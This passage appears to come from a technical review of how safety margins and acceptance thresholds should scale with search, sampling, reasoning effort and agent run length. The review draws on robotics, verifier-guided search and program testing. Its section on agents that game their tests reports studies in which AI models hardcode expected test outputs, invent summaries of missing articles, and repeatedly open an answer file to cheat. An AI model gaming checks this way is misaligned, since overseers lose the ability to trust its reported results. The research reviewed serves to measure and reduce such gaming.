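Splitting the risk equally between steps adds unnecessary clearance when only one step is dangerous. If a 10-step plan crosses open ground and passes through one doorway, the planner can allocate nearly all of the 5% risk to the doorway and needs only about 16 centimetres of clearance there instead of 26. Splitting the risk is also too cautious if the same error persists throughout the plan. A robot that is 10 centimetres to the left of its estimated position at one step is probably still too far left at the next. If the error never changes, 16 centimetres is enough for any number of steps. Brudermüller and colleagues account for persistent errors by checking only the worst moment of each sampled scenario.

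They also object that the scenario approach is usually far too conservative and that its theory mostly covers convex or nearly convex problems. Obstacle avoidance is often not convex, because a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but a blend of the two routes may hit it.

A simpler method accepts a plan if it fails in at most 5% of the sampled scenarios, but this is too optimistic. A plan with a true failure rate of 8% fails in 5 or fewer of 100 scenarios 18% of the time. If the planner has ten such plans and their results are independent, at least one passes 86% of the time.

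Brudermüller and colleagues tighten the threshold by an amount that depends on the number of samples and the desired confidence. If a plan is chosen before the samples are drawn, a binomial calculation shows that it can fail in at most 1 of 100 scenarios, or 38 of 1,000, for us to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%. Their guarantee likewise assumes that the plan is independent of the samples, which is not strictly true when the planner uses them to choose the plan. They report that the method still worked reliably in simulation and on a robot arm reaching across a conveyor belt past a randomly moving box.

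With ten candidate plans, a union bound would require a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for each. Even a plan with no failures in 100 scenarios would not meet this, because a plan with a 5% failure rate has a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 scenarios without a failure. The planner would need more scenarios, or it could choose a plan first and then test it on 100 new scenarios, which would keep the threshold at one failure.

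### Evidence from learned world models

Some planners replace the cost map with a learned world model, which predicts how a situation will change after each action. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested several such planners on a simulated robot that drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The model learned only from recorded driving, and each run ended at the first violation. Two planners sampled many action sequences. A third improved its previous plan using gradients, which show how small changes to the actions affect the predicted result. A fourth, the combined planner, started with a small sampled search and then refined its plan with gradients.

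All four planners predicted higher returns than they achieved. The gap was 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30 steps. This increase doesn't prove that longer planning causes more exploitation, because Younger trained a separate model for each horizon. Much of the gap probably came from the value function, which was deliberately trained to fit better-than-average outcomes. The combined planner didn't overestimate its returns measurably more than the sampling planner did. The planner that used gradients alone overestimated the most at 20 and 30 steps, and it also had the most violations.

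Younger also varied search strength directly, with a horizon of 10 steps. On the easier of two tasks, giving the sampling planners 128 times as many action sequences raised their violation rates from 23% to 24% and from 18% to 26%. On the harder task, the rates hardly changed. Each rate comes from 120 runs, so even the larger increase could be due to chance. These results give little evidence that the margin had to grow with search, though they can't rule out a moderate effect.

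The size of the margin mattered much more. Each planner had to keep a set distance from hazards, as predicted by the model. On the easier task, increasing this distance from zero to 0.5 metres cut the combined planner's violation rate from 57% to 7%, but its return peaked at 0.1 metres. On the harder task, which had more obstacles, the violation rate fell from 37% to 13% at both 0.1 and 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at 0.5 metres because the planner often found no acceptable plan nearby and had to act anyway.

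At distances of 0.1 metres or more, 93% to 98% of each planner's violations followed a plan that already broke the model's own safety limit. A fallback action for such cases, which Younger had not built, might therefore prevent more violations than a larger margin would.

A flaw in a planner's objective can also cause failures that appear to come from a long horizon. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a world model that steers an agent through two rooms joined by a door. The planner minimises the distance between the model's internal descriptions of the predicted final state and the goal. It reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away.

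The difference arose because the internal distance stopped rising once the agent was about 80 units from the goal, and fell slightly beyond 120 units. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore lower the cost, and 26 of 37 failed attempts ended further from the goal than they began. Prediction error was not the cause. The planner predicted only 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the model's error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

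Singh kept the model and replaced only the objective. A cost learned from the number of steps between recorded frames raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 98%, the same as on the near ones. A simpler cost, based on a linear estimate of the agent's position, reached 88%. The learned cost probably did better because it reflected the extra distance around the wall between the rooms. The old objective ranked the plans wrongly, so a margin that grew with the horizon but added the same amount to every plan would not have helped, because it would have left the ranking unchanged.

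The learned cost did worse with a second world model, whose predictions were less accurate. It reached 34% of the distant goals, compared with 70% for the position estimate and 14% for the original objective. When Singh trained the cost on real frames alone, its error was 74% higher on the second model's predicted states than on real ones. Training it on predicted states too cut this gap to 11%, and the 34% result comes from this improved version. All of these tests used one simple environment and a single training run for each model.

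## Does more reasoning time or a longer agent run call for a larger margin?

A robot planner compares paths on a cost map, but language models can use extra computation in several other ways. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists samples, reasoning steps, search depth, verification rounds and tool calls as possible parts of a computation budget. Only some of these involve a learned objective.

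A system that searches for a solution writes several possible next steps, scores them with a learned verifier and keeps the one with the highest score. Because it uses these scores at every choice, it also selects for the verifier's errors. A model that reasons for longer writes more text before it answers. Its training rewarded some kinds of reasoning over others, but usually nothing scores the reasoning at deployment. An agent, such as one that repairs software, acts, sees the result and tries again, often with the aim of passing handwritten tests. A wrong program can pass these tests, so they are also a proxy, though not a learned one.

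### Search guided by a verifier

The problem appeared early in translation systems, which commonly use beam search. Beam search builds a sentence word by word and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations. That number is called the beam width. Koehn and Knowles reported in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) that translation quality improved as the beam widened to a modest size, then fell. Wider beams found translations that were more probable under the model but often too short, since each added word lowers a sentence's probability. Correcting the score for length reduced the decline but did not remove it.

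Cobbe and colleagues found a similar peak in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Their verifier predicted whether a complete solution to a school math problem was right. Accuracy rose as the system chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then declined.

Newer systems also score unfinished solutions, often with a process reward model, which rates each step. For example, a system might keep four partial solutions, write four continuations of each, keep the best four of those 16, and repeat until the solutions are complete.

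*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared verifier-guided search with independent sampling on two 7-billion-parameter models, measuring how often at least one finished solution was right. On school mathematics, search with a process reward model was more than 20 percentage points ahead when each method finished one solution, but about 5 points behind when each finished 32. On harder problems, the search used a verifier that predicts whether a partial solution will end in the right answer. It fell behind sampling at 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with this verifier, the system had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded.

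This measure favours independent sampling, because a real system would still have to pick the right answer from the 32. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured the accuracy of the answer the system returned. Over 23 sets of mathematics problems, choosing among 8 complete solutions gave 72.7%, while the best step-level search gave 71.9% and used far more computation. Keeping only the top continuation at each step gave 71.6% with 6 candidates per step and 71.2% with 20. The verifier's scores were also less reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with final correctness was about 0.5 near the end but 0.37 ten steps earlier.

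Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, argue that a larger pool gives dead ends more chances to get a lucky score, and that the risk compounds over the steps. Their theorem puts a lower limit on the failure rate at each step, but it doesn't show that the rate rises with the number of candidates. Suppose 10% of continuations can still lead to the right answer, these truly deserve a score 2 points higher than the rest, and all scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. This fits the theorem's assumptions, yet a system that keeps only the top candidate does better with a wider search:

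| Candidates per step | Still on track after one step | Still on track after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | almost never |
| 16 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 87% | 25% |

Taking more steps is a greater danger here than comparing more options. A system that takes more steps needs a lower risk at each one, unless it can recover from mistakes. Comparing more options does harm when the learned objective's errors are larger or more frequent on bad options, such as the unusual ones that score highest in large searches despite being worthless.

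Joo and Klabjan's own results also show no harm from wider search in the range they tested. Raising the budget from 16 to 64 candidates improved ordinary step-level search on all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

The remedy penalizes keeping similar partial solutions, which probably share the same scoring error. With a coefficient of 1, the penalty is 2 for two identical solutions and about 1.4 for two unrelated ones. After the penalty, a nearly identical pair with scores of 3.0 and 2.9 totals 3.9, while an unrelated pair with 3.0 and 2.6 totals 4.2, so the system keeps the unrelated pair. The coefficient depends on how much the step scores vary within a solution, so it changes with the problem but not with the size of the search. On MATH-500, quadrupling the budget reduced the benefit of the penalty from 4.4 to 2.2 points for one model and increased it from 0.6 to 3.8 for the other.

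### Tests that accept or reject

Many programming systems generate programs until one passes a set of tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this method on short programming tasks. The system submitted the first program that passed the standard tests, and a larger hidden set of tests showed whether it was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, an incorrect one lost a chosen number of points, and finding no passing program earned 0. When an incorrect program lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even with no penalty for computation.

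On any single task, more attempts do not make an accepted program less reliable. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of returning a right answer after N independent attempts as

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the share of attempts that are right and accepted, and s is the share that are accepted, whether right or wrong. An accepted answer is right with probability a/s, whatever N is.

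The limit arises because tasks differ in difficulty, as Stroebl and colleagues explain. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with half of all attempts right and no wrong program accepted. On the other half, 1% of attempts are right and 5% are wrong but pass. If a wrong program costs 4 points, the results are:

| Attempt | Share of programs accepted on this attempt that are wrong | Average points if the system stops here |
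|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 81% | −0.23 |

Accepting a program is worthwhile only if the chance that it is wrong is below 20%, so the system should stop after two attempts or require stronger evidence from the third onwards. This margin grows with the number of attempts because each failure is evidence that the task is hard.

A stricter threshold can also help when an agent makes more attempts, because they provide replacements for rejected answers. Iyengar analysed a software-repair agent. A language model rated the probability that each of the agent's patches was correct, and returning no patch counted as a failure. With one attempt, rejecting patches rated below 0.5 lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there were no other patches to replace the correct ones that were rejected. A planning method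 that estimated error rates from a small labelled sample chose no threshold for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The strictest threshold was not always best, and a simpler version of the method wrongly chose it for 16 attempts.

Some of the extra computation can go into checking. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Iyengar replaced a single call to a language-model judge with a majority vote over nine calls. This raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64, so larger searches gained more. On MATH-500 the change made almost no difference. A third of the wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight available judges, so adding votes mostly repeated the same mistakes.

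Changing the model can require recalibration even if the tests stay the same. In Iyengar's data, the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, which writes fewer wrong programs overall.

### Longer reasoning

When a model reasons for longer, there is usually no proxy score to deduct a margin from. A designer can still limit the length of the reasoning or fall back on a default when the model seems unsure. If the model instead writes several chains of reasoning and a verifier picks one, this is best-of-n sampling, which carries the same risk of overoptimization.

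Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning might lower accuracy. One task consisted of trivial questions whose answer was always 2, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, with irrelevant mathematics or computer code added. In one version, the researchers requested different amounts of reasoning. In another, they did not specify an amount, but collected five responses per question and sorted them by length.

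When questions contained irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When questions contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest, but there was no such fall when the researchers requested longer reasoning. Some of the drop may therefore have come from confusion that also made the responses longer, rather than from the length itself. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and it improved when asked to reason more about questions containing irrelevant code. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high even with extended reasoning.

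Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions and found that longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy for most of them. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of thinking, found clear gains from low to medium effort but almost none for GPT 5.4 Pro between its two highest settings. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents.

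More reasoning can also improve one aspect of a task without improving another. *BVB* (2026) had models reconstruct videos in 3D software. Three recent OpenAI models scored higher overall at the highest reasoning effort than at the lowest, but while one component of the score generally rose with effort, the other stayed flat or fell. The paper suggests that the models used the extra reasoning to refine the visual match but not to check facts such as the number of objects.

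These results support testing a model at the effort level its users will choose. They don't establish that a margin should grow with effort, because accuracy sometimes rises, sometimes levels off and sometimes falls. The declines also differ from overoptimization, since the experiments did not measure a proxy score that rose as accuracy fell.

### Agents that game their tests

Unlike independent sampling, an agent can deliberately look for flaws in its tests. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games and found that average cheating rates ranged from 8.5% to 28.5% across 12 models. But these models differ in their training and many other ways, so the range can't show whether more search increases cheating.

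The quality of the tests also affects how often agents exploit them. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that three coding agents wrote the expected test outputs directly into their programs on 0% to 2.1% of 145 clearly specified problems. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid solutions, the rates were 22% to 44%.

An experiment has to vary effort or the number of attempts within one model to isolate the effect of search. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) varied reasoning effort in six models across eight settings. In one setting, a programming problem had a faulty test, and a model gamed it by writing a program that passed every test, including the faulty one. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and gamed it by inventing a summary.

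All six models gamed the tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. Reinforcement learning for reasoning had a clearer effect, raising the average rate of gaming by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open models. The reward used in training can therefore affect an agent's behaviour even when no learned objective is present at deployment.

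Longer runs give a model more chances to cheat. In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues had five models play ten word-guessing games in a row, remembering the earlier games as they went. The models could open a file that contained the answer. Two models never opened it. The other three often played several games before opening it, and then almost always cheated again.

The share of runs with at least one incident can only rise as a run continues. If the chance of cheating were a constant 5% per game, about 40% of runs would include cheating by the tenth game. But a constant chance would not explain why cheating almost always recurs after the first incident. That recurrence gives designers a reason to end a run, or clear its memory, once cheating occurs.

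More reasoning effort can also mean more attempts. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents had four hours to improve machine learning algorithms. Raising one agent's effort setting from lowest to highest increased its median number of evaluations from 4 to 16. Choosing the best of 16 noisy scores instead of the best of 4 strengthens the optimizer's curse, even if the agent never tries to cheat.

Neither the effort experiment nor the word-game experiment measured how a given model's test-gaming in long coding runs changes with effort or with the number of attempts allowed, the evidence that would matter most here. Their results therefore don't show whether a margin for such agents should grow, or how quickly.

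Some safeguards work without such a rule. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip an impossible task. In the setting with the missing article, this cut the rate of gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%, but it worked less well on the programming problems. Explicitly forbidding the relevant trick also reduced gaming in most models but did not eliminate it.

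### Exact checkers

Some checkers never accept a wrong answer. One is Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a formal proof. In Iyengar's formula, a then equals s, so any accepted proof is correct. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 1,000 attempts find a proof 63% of the time and 10,000 almost always do, and the extra attempts require no margin on the proof's correctness.

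The formal statement may still differ from what people meant. Suppose a designer wants a program that sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. If one attempt in 10,000 produces this program and no attempt produces a correct one, the system returns the empty-list program 1% of the time with 100 attempts and 63% of the time with 10,000.

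An exact checker also stops being an exact objective if the system rewards partial success. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model with a reward that gave partial credit for code that compiled but failed verification. The model quickly learned to earn more reward, but according to the paper, this did not necessarily mean progress on the original tasks. A search at deployment that ranked candidates by the same partial credit would have the same weakness.

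A person can fix the sorting example by adding the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. That correction covers every later attempt. If the system writes the formal statements itself and can try many versions, it may select one that is easy to prove because it requires too little. People then need to review the statement it selects, though they can leave the proof to the checker.
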